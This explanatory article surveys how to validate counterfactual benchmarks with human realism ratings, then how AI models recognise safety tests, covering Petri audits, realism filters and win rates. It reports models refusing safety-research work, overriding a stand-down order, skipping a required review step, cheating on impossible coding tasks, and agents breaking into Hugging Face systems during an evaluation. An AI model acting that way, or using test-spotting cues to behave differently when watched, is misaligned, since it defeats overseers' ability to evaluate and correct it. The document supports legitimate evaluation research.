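In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use counterfactual problems, among other tests, to find out whether models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning reason or rely on memory. For this purpose, whether a problem can be solved matters more than whether it looks realistic. Two invented problems show the difference. "A baker makes 40 rolls, sells 55 and takes the rest home. How many does she take home?" reads like a school exercise but has no sensible answer. "If a week had five days, how many weeks would there be in 30 days?" would look odd in a textbook, but the answer is plainly 6. Choosing between them by rated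 realism would therefore keep the unsolvable problem.

Auditors of altered problems need to solve each one without seeing the answer key, then compare their answer with the key. They should do the same with some of the originals, because the original key may also contain mistakes. If auditors reject 8% of the altered problems and 5% of the originals, the editing has probably added about 3 percentage points of error.

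### Recent reviews by people who knew about the edits

Several recent benchmarks include a human review, but the reviewers usually know what has changed.

In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite social media claims and tested whether search systems still find the right fact-check. The rewrites made changes such as adding typos, replacing names or changing the dialect. The researchers used a second GPT-4o prompt to accept or reject each rewrite. Three of them then compared 60 rewrites with the original claims, judging whether the fact-check still applied, whether the main claim was the same, and whether a typical social media user might write the new version.

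The reviewers approved all 30 rewrites that GPT-4o had accepted, and the paper's figures imply that they also approved 24 of the 30 it had rejected. The automatic filter was therefore stricter than necessary, and it may have removed a particular kind of natural rewrite. However, the reviewers were judging their own project's output and could see the originals.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) tests programs that write peer reviews by damaging the logic of published papers. One edit lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807 so that it no longer supported the paper's conclusion. Three postgraduate researchers assessed 92 altered papers with the edits highlighted. They judged that 90.2% of the edits made the paper less sound, that 91.3% were plausible and that 79.4% were minimal.

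In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They insert a flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning and record whether its response changes. One language model wrote the arguments and another screened them. Each argument had to lead to one specific wrong answer, contain a flaw that a non-expert could believe, and be otherwise coherent. The checks reduced 8,499 items to 7,186. Eight graduate students also reviewed a random sample of 70 items, with two students per item and an explanation of each flaw provided.

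The table compares what raters knew in the five studies.

| Study | Raters | What they knew | Originals judged on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Paid online workers | Some texts were altered | Yes |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 378 adults | Some texts were altered | Yes |
| Magomere and colleagues | Three of the researchers | Both versions of each claim | No |
| Dycke and Gurevych | Three postgraduate researchers | Where each edit was | No |
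| Han and colleagues | Eight graduate students | What the flaw was | No |

Showing reviewers the edit makes sense for checking validity, since they could easily overlook one altered number in a research paper. But it means their ratings can't be used to judge how detectable the edits are. The 91.3% for plausible edits doesn't mean that an unsuspecting reader would have accepted that share of them. Likewise, a student who has just read an explanation of a flaw can call it subtle but can no longer tell whether they would have missed it.

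### What an agreement figure means

Han and colleagues report that their reviewers agreed on 85.5% of the items that two people had judged. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers usually adjust for it with the statistic kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The version in RFEval, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, sets $P_e$ to one half for a yes-or-no question. It is therefore just the observed agreement on a different scale:

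$$2 \times 0.855 - 1 = 0.71.$$

The more common version, Cohen's kappa, estimates chance agreement from how often each reviewer accepts an item. The two can differ widely when reviewers accept nearly every item. In an invented example, two reviewers both accept 830 of 1,000 items, both reject 25 and disagree on 145. Their agreement is again 85.5%, and the prevalence-adjusted kappa is 0.71. But each accepts about 90% of the items, so they would agree on about 82% by chance, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.18.

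The low value reflects how little the reviewers agree on which items are bad, which is what the review was meant to find out. They agree that most items are fine, but of the 170 items that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only 25. The value is sometimes called misleading because it penalises reviewers for working on a good set of items. A paper should therefore print the full two-by-two table, from which readers can calculate either version.

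Dycke and Gurevych use an agreement statistic that follows the same formula when there are two reviewers and two possible answers. It was 0.62 (about 81% agreement) on whether an edit was plausible, but only 0.20 (about 60%) on whether the edit made the paper less sound. For instance, the researchers could not always agree on whether inserting the word "significant" did any damage. So although the shares of plausible and damaging edits are almost equal, the share of damaging edits is much less reliable.

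### How many judgements a claim of realism needs

Suppose raters make 100 guesses and get 50 right. It is tempting to conclude that they cannot tell the items apart. The 95% interval for their true accuracy is approximately

$$0.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.5 \pm 0.098,$$

or about 40% to 60%. An accuracy of 60% would matter. Raters would reach it if a fifth of the altered items had an unmistakable flaw, no originals did, and the raters called everything else original. If a model used that flaw to find the marked answer, and otherwise solved 55% of the items, it would score 64%.

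A 95% confidence interval that extends 5 points on either side takes about 385 guesses, and one that extends 3 points takes about 1,070. A tester who wants to claim that altered items are practically undetectable should decide beforehand what accuracy would be low enough, say 55%, and then collect enough guesses to show that the whole interval lies below it. Failing to find a significant difference from 50% is not enough, because that result is easiest to get with a small sample.

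These calculations assume independent guesses. Ten people reading the same strange sentence are likely to make the same judgement, so their answers supply less information than ten answers about ten sentences. If each item gets $m$ judgements and the correlation between judgements of the same item is $\rho$, the effective number of judgements is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}.$$

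Morris and colleagues gathered ten answers per sentence, 2,000 in all. If answers about the same sentence had a correlation of 0.2, a value chosen here for illustration, the 2,000 answers would be worth about 710 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points. Their finding would easily hold with the wider margin, but a result of 53% might not be distinguishable from 50%. With a fixed budget, a tester usually learns more about a benchmark by adding items than by adding raters per item.

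A result with no errors also has a margin of error. Magomere and colleagues found no errors among the 30 rewrites that the filter accepted, but if 10% of all accepted rewrites had errors, a sample of 30 would still contain none of them about 4% of the time.

### What people do not notice

Even a large, blind guessing test measures only the differences its raters can detect, and a model may detect others. Few readers would notice the double spaces that distinguished the human-written abstracts in Voznyuk and Grabovoy's study. People also found SugarCrepe's wrong captions more sensible than those in older benchmarks, yet a captioning model could usually pick the right caption without the picture.

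Contradictions that take arithmetic to notice are also easy to miss. Someone skimming Elin Strand's biography might not notice that her ages no longer fit a birth year of 1921, but a model asked for her age has to do the subtraction.

Other errors are visible only to specialists. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models*, generate hospital records of patients who receive a rarely prescribed drug, as extra training data for a program that recommends medication. A language model takes several real records, selects the patient who could most plausibly have received the drug, and changes the diagnoses, procedures and other drugs to fit. In one example, its output describes a patient with a post-term pregnancy and viral infections as having little in common with the drug's usual recipients. A rater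 without medical training can't judge whether that is right. If lay raters do no better than chance on such records, the result reflects their lack of medical knowledge more than the realism of the records.

Specialists who read one record at a time can still miss a pattern across many. To help the language model, Kang and colleagues list the diagnoses, procedures and drugs that are most strongly associated with the target drug. They measure the association by relative risk,

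$$\text{RR}(c, m) = \frac{P(c \mid m)}{P(c \mid \neg m)},$$

which compares how often a feature $c$ occurs in admissions with the drug $m$ and without it. Suppose a diagnosis occurs in 30% of real admissions with the drug and 3% of those without, a relative risk of 10. If the language model took the hint too eagerly and put that diagnosis in 60% of the generated records, each record would look perfectly ordinary to a clinician. A classifier trained on thousands of them could learn that the diagnosis makes a record more likely to be generated. To rule this out, the tester has to compare frequencies across the whole set or train such a classifier.

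Raters also mistakenly reject real items. In the two studies of reviews, they suspected 19% and 21% of the originals. Real documents can seem unrealistic because they contain typos, clumsy sentences or descriptions of unusual lives. A rater who doesn't know Singlish or Jamaican Patois has little basis for judging whether a tweet in it is natural.

### Choosing a cut-off

A tester who wants to remove unrealistic items has to choose a cutoff. Morris and colleagues propose accepting an altered item if no more than a set share of judges call it altered, but they do not specify the share.

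With few judges, whether an item is kept often depends on chance. If three people judge an item that half of all readers would find suspicious, and the tester drops items that at least two judges suspect, the item survives half the time. With ten judges and a threshold of four, it survives about 17% of the time. The ten-judge rule is hardly harsher on good items, since an item that 19% of readers would suspect, like the average original in Morris and colleagues' study, has about a 10% chance of removal under either rule.

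Some items pass only because their few raters happened to be lenient, so the final set will look more realistic than it is if it is judged by the same ratings used to select it. A new group of raters should judge a sample of the items that passed, again mixed with originals.

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler on how similar a replacement word must be to the original and how similar the whole sentence must remain, and they added a grammar checker. On the film-review sentences, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and accuracy in the guessing test fell from 69.2% to 58.8%. The share of sentences for which TextFooler could change BERT's classification fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. BERT dates from 2018, so neither figure describes current models, but the results still show that the same classifier can look fragile or fairly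 robust depending on the standard used.

TextFooler keeps trying replacements until one works, and strict limits also rule out some harmless ones, so the fall of 76 points doesn't mean that 76% of the sentences had been false alarms. The result depended mainly on what counted as a synonym. Without the new limit on word similarity, TextFooler succeeded on 52.9% of the sentences, while removing the grammar checker made almost no difference to the success rate (11.6%).

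Counterfactual items often state surprising things on purpose, so raters may find them suspicious even when the editing has no flaw. A cut-off based on suspicion would then remove these items, and the test would measure only how a model handles changes that readers find unremarkable. Testers can limit this problem by asking raters what made them suspicious and removing only items with a fault in the text, such as a broken sentence or a contradiction.

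Benchmark developers should apply the same realism cut-off to original and altered items. If raters remove odd-looking items only from the altered set, the originals will keep theirs, and the robustness gap may shrink for that reason alone. Dropping a pair whenever raters reject either version keeps the two sets matched, and reporting the gap at several cut-offs shows how much the result depends on the one chosen.

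## Safety tests that models recognise as artificial

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported on a test of Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. Researchers had placed a sentence about pizza toppings in a random collection of documents and asked the model about pizza toppings. The model quoted the right sentence, but added that the sentence seemed out of place among documents about programming languages, startups and finding work you love, and that someone might have inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

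Noticing the odd sentence did not distort that test, because the model's task was to find it. In a safety test, the item is a whole scenario, with instructions, files, messages from a user and the results of commands. Testers record what the model does when it has a chance to misbehave, for example by sabotaging research. An implausible file, name or instruction can reveal that the scenario is artificial, and a model that infers it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use, which testers call deployment. As with shortcuts, a cue in the scenario does not show that the model acted on it.

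### Prompted and unprompted awareness

In March 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, described evaluation awareness as a model's capability and tendency to notice that it is being evaluated. Testers measure the tendency, called unprompted awareness, by the share of runs in which a model mentions a possible test in its answers or written reasoning. They measure the capability, called prompted awareness, by asking a model to tell tests from deployment. When Apollo showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet a real test transcript and asked for its purpose, the model almost always said it was a test of alignment. Fortune (2025) later reported unprompted awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which told testers it thought they were testing it.

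A model can suspect a test without writing that it does, so the unprompted rate is probably too low. The prompted rate may be too high, because the question itself raises the possibility of a test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat the unprompted rate as a lower limit on awareness and the prompted rate as probably closer to an upper limit.

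The unprompted rate also depends on which model reads the transcripts. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared several judge models' ratings of 65 transcripts with one person's ratings. The correlation was 0.82 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.25 for GPT-5.4. When Opus 5 scored about 40 qualities at once instead of awareness alone, its awareness scores averaged one point below the person's on a ten-point scale.

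Models also mistake deployment for testing. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave two Claude models harmful requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. Both models mentioned a possible test in about 1% of responses. When asked to rate the realism of real coding sessions, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently called them tests. Testers therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test in deployment, as a baseline, just as human raters have to judge some unaltered items.

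### Which cues models mention

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models completed interactions and asked whether each came from an evaluation. They also sorted the models' reasons into four groups: the layout of the task, artificial details such as made-up websites, memory of a known benchmark, and reasoning about what the prompt was for.

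Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used these groups to compare six small open models with 1 to about 14 billion parameters. The models classified 400 prompts as evaluation or deployment and explained their answers, and a larger model sorted the explanations. Below 5 billion parameters, layout and artificial details made up over 90% of the reasons. In models with 12 billion or more, they made up about 60%, while remembered benchmarks and reasoning about purpose made up about 35%.

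Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its answer. They also estimated how much each token pushed two Phi-3 models towards "evaluation". The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total influence in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. This is consistent with larger models relying less on isolated signals and more on the prompt as a whole, but the comparison covers only two models.

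The prompts may have exaggerated the role of layout, because half of them contrasted school mathematics problems with chatbot conversations, which look very different. The study also included no model near the size of today's leading ones. If the trend continues in larger models, tidying up the layout will do less and less to make a test convincing.

### Awareness caused by the setting or by the task

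The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tried to separate the effect of an unconvincing simulation from that of a suspicious task. In *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's commands. Because Petri's standard version often produced unrealistic tools and results, they built a setting that closely imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

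For comparison, they took logs of the institute's staff using Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and had the auditor recreate those tasks in simulation. This gave three sets of transcripts.

| Transcripts | Task | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Staff using Claude Code | Ordinary | Real |
| The same tasks, simulated | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | High-stakes | Simulated |

Comparing the first two sets shows how recognisable the setting is, and comparing the last two shows what the task adds to that. When given one transcript from each of the first two sets, most models did worse than chance at identifying the simulated one. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models could still distinguish sabotage tests from the staff's sessions, often explaining that the situations in the tests were unusually sensitive.

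Differences between models may have helped or misled the judges in this comparison of settings, because all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge saw simulated sessions that it had produced itself. A judge that scored well below chance would also be able to tell the two sets apart, even though it mislabelled them.

Souly and colleagues argue that some tasks may unavoidably make models suspect they are being tested, because many risks arise only in situations that models rarely encounter today. They add that this need not invalidate a test, because the same tasks would arouse the same suspicion if they came up in deployment.

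Without written reasoning, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. With reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%. These figures count any mention, and the models often went on to do the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. In Petri, the auditor can undo part of a conversation and try again, for instance after the model voices suspicion. A rate based only on the final version of each conversation leaves out suspicions voiced in discarded versions, so the study also reports averages over all versions.

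### The realism win rate

Kissane and colleagues measured prompted awareness with a score that works like a forced choice between an original and an altered item. A judge model receives one audit transcript, meaning a transcript from a simulated safety test, and one deployment transcript, and ranks them by realism. If the judge compares an audit with $N$ deployment transcripts and prefers the audit $k$ times, its realism win rate is

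$$W = \frac{k}{N}.$$

A rate near 0% means that the judge nearly always identifies the audit, and guessing would give a rate of 50%. The rate can exceed 50% if the judge finds simulated transcripts more convincing than real ones.

The researchers gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code to copy from. In five scenarios that asked Sonnet 4.5 to fix a program with an impossible test, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Real materials helped much less in a scenario where the model learned that it would be shut down and had a way to prevent it. The win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario. The rewrite raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials raised it to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found a similar limit in conversations without coding. More realistic user messages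 did not make whole audits harder to recognise as artificial, because the scenarios were still harmful and the conversations still had an unnatural structure.

The win rate also depends on how the tester presents the transcripts. Menon compared ten audits with ten deployment transcripts in both orders, and the judges favoured whichever came second. Swapping the order changed the win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. With the order balanced, Sonnet 4.5 still gave the audits a win rate of 28% to 45%. But when the same judge rated transcripts one at a time, every audit scored below every deployment transcript, which implies a win rate of zero. The sample is small, but it shows that pairwise comparison and individual rating, both sensible ways to measure realism, can give very different results.

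A judge also reads parts of the transcript that the tested model had not seen when it acted. An obvious sign that the test is artificial may appear near the end, too late to have affected an earlier decision.

### Filtering and refining the auditor's actions

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* added a realism filter. A separate model checks each of the auditor's actions before the tested model receives it, and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. The filter is supposed to remove inconsistent results and obvious bait but keep features the test needs, such as access to sensitive information. On Claude models, the filter alone reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 37.2%, and rewritten scenarios alone by 21.7%. Together they reduced it by 47.3%. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a later version of the tool, leaves the filter off by default, so testers who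 publish awareness rates should state whether they used it.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used standard Petri and the filter as baselines for a method that needs more computation. The auditor drafts its next action, a copy of the tested model explains what looks artificial, and the auditor revises the draft. Another copy compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like deployment. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of this process, and a copy of the tested model then chose among the four results in a knockout. A second method replaced the simulated coding setting with a real agent program, such as Claude Code, while the auditor still supplied the user's messages and the results of commands.

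The table shows realism win rates (%). The refinement results come from 149 scenarios. The results for the real program come from a separate set of 24 coding scenarios, 12 of which are rewordings of the other 12.

| Tested model | Standard → refined | Standard → real program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 → 26 | 9 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 → 7 | 2 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 → 6 | 0.1 → 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 → 23 | 1 → 3 |

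Refinement improved the score for every model, but Opus 4.8 still identified the audit in 93% of comparisons. With the real program, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. In the coding scenarios, the filter never raised GPT-5.5's win rate above 1%.

The tested model both guides the refinement and judges the result, so part of the gain may be specific to that model's judgements. SugarCrepe had a similar weakness, because its captions passed the checks of the models that filtered them but not those of other models. Some independent support comes from a person who rated stated awareness lower in the refined audits without knowing which method had produced each transcript. However, the ratings covered only transcripts that a judge model had already flagged.

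An earlier version of the method shows why a tester should report both kinds of awareness. For Opus 4.7, the average score for stated awareness fell from 19% of the maximum to under 1%, but the win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, which means the model could still identify the tests in 89% of comparisons when asked.

To measure the setting separately from the task, Ahlqvist and colleagues also took the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared each simulation with the original in both orders. Refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 points, but for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 neither method on its own reached 20%. The simulated setting was therefore still recognisable when the task was harmless and the same as in the real session.

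Souly and colleagues had found simulated ordinary work nearly indistinguishable from real sessions. Newer models may be better at spotting simulations, but the result also depends on which sessions are compared. When Ahlqvist and colleagues compared each simulation with all 50 real sessions instead of only its own original, even standard Petri had a win rate of 31.3% with Sonnet 4.6. Differences between tasks can hide signs of simulation that are clear when both sessions involve the same task.

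### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A test can be valid even if models recognise it as artificial. In Kissane and colleagues' impossible coding tasks, Sonnet 4.5 cheated at about the same rate in the more realistic audits as in the others. The researchers caution that models might change their behaviour only when nearly certain that a situation is real, and a win rate of 32.8% falls well short of that. Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in Souly and colleagues' tests, and it also refused twice during their real work. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that the refusals were not just a reaction to being tested.

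When behaviour does change, awareness of being tested may not be the reason. Anthropic found that several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the more realistic version of Petri. The new scenarios introduced opportunities for misconduct later and surrounded them with routine material, and some models missed them. A lower rate of misconduct could therefore mean that the models behaved better, or only that they noticed fewer opportunities.

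Ahlqvist and colleagues found that, after refinement, a judge model's score for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the tested model monitors pollution at a power station. In the original audit, GPT-5.5 found that the station had exceeded its limits, and later overrode an order to stand down when it learned that managers were about to send false figures to the regulator. In the refined audit, the station was within its permit, nobody was about to submit false figures and the manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the approved channel. The refinement may have changed GPT-5.5's belief about being tested, but it also changed the facts that had prompted the drastic action.

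The refined audits also created new ways to fail. One included a rule that Opus 4.8's manager reviewed any reports to senior staff, and the model skipped this step. The original audit had no such rule. The refined audits were also longer, more gradual and less openly harmful. Ahlqvist and colleagues interpret the changed scores in their earlier experiments as a sign that awareness affects audits, but these differences in content could also have changed the scores.

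A model can also recognise a test and still misbehave. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated on their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, reproduced parts of the incident with publicly available models and found that the agents in their reproductions often mentioned that they might be in a test. They also note that OpenAI's agents had recognised a well-known public benchmark during the real incident. OpenAI's agents were right that they were being evaluated, but the break-in was real. A rule that discarded every run in which a model recognised a test would have discarded this incident.

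The kind of test a model infers may matter more than whether it infers one. In the reproduction, agents most often thought they were being tested on whether they would invent data when a task was impossible. They less often suspected a test of ability, and rarely a test of alignment. Slocum and colleagues think that suspecting an ability test could encourage persistent hacking, while suspecting an alignment test could discourage it. A single awareness rate would combine these beliefs, even though they may have opposite effects on behaviour. The researchers doubt that awareness was the main cause of the cheating, because the rate of attempts was nearly 100%.

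### What a comparison must hold fixed

The simplest analysis compares runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not. The invented figures below show how this comparison can mislead. They give the number of runs with misconduct out of 100 in an obvious scenario and 100 in a subtle one.

| Scenario | Model mentions a test | Model does not mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 3 of 60 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
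| Subtle | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Both | 5 of 70 (7%) | 20 of 130 (15%) |

Overall, misconduct seems to be half as common when the model mentions a test, but within each scenario the mention makes no difference. The overall difference arises because the obviously artificial scenario causes both more suspicion and less misconduct.

To measure the effect of awareness, a tester has to change a cue that the scenario is artificial and keep everything else the same. That includes the task, the opportunity for misconduct and its place in the conversation, the consequences, the available tools, the people the model can consult, the model's settings and the judge's instructions. For example, a file could have an obviously invented company name in one version and an ordinary name in the other. As a control, the tester could then subtract the effect of swapping one ordinary name for another.

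The tester also has to confirm that the cue changed how often the model suspected a test, and what kind of test it suspected. If suspicion did not change, the tester cannot conclude anything about awareness from a zero effect. If the model noticed the opportunity for misconduct less often in one version, the comparison has the same problem as Anthropic's more realistic scenarios. The tester could analyse only the runs where the model noticed it, but this would not fully solve the problem, because the cue may have affected which runs those were.

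Fortune describes a change outside safety testing that comes close to this design. Cognition, which builds coding agents, found that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts when it believed it was running out of room for text. Cognition switched on a mode with space for a million tokens but still capped use at 200,000. According to the company, the model then believed it had plenty of room and stopped taking the shortcuts.
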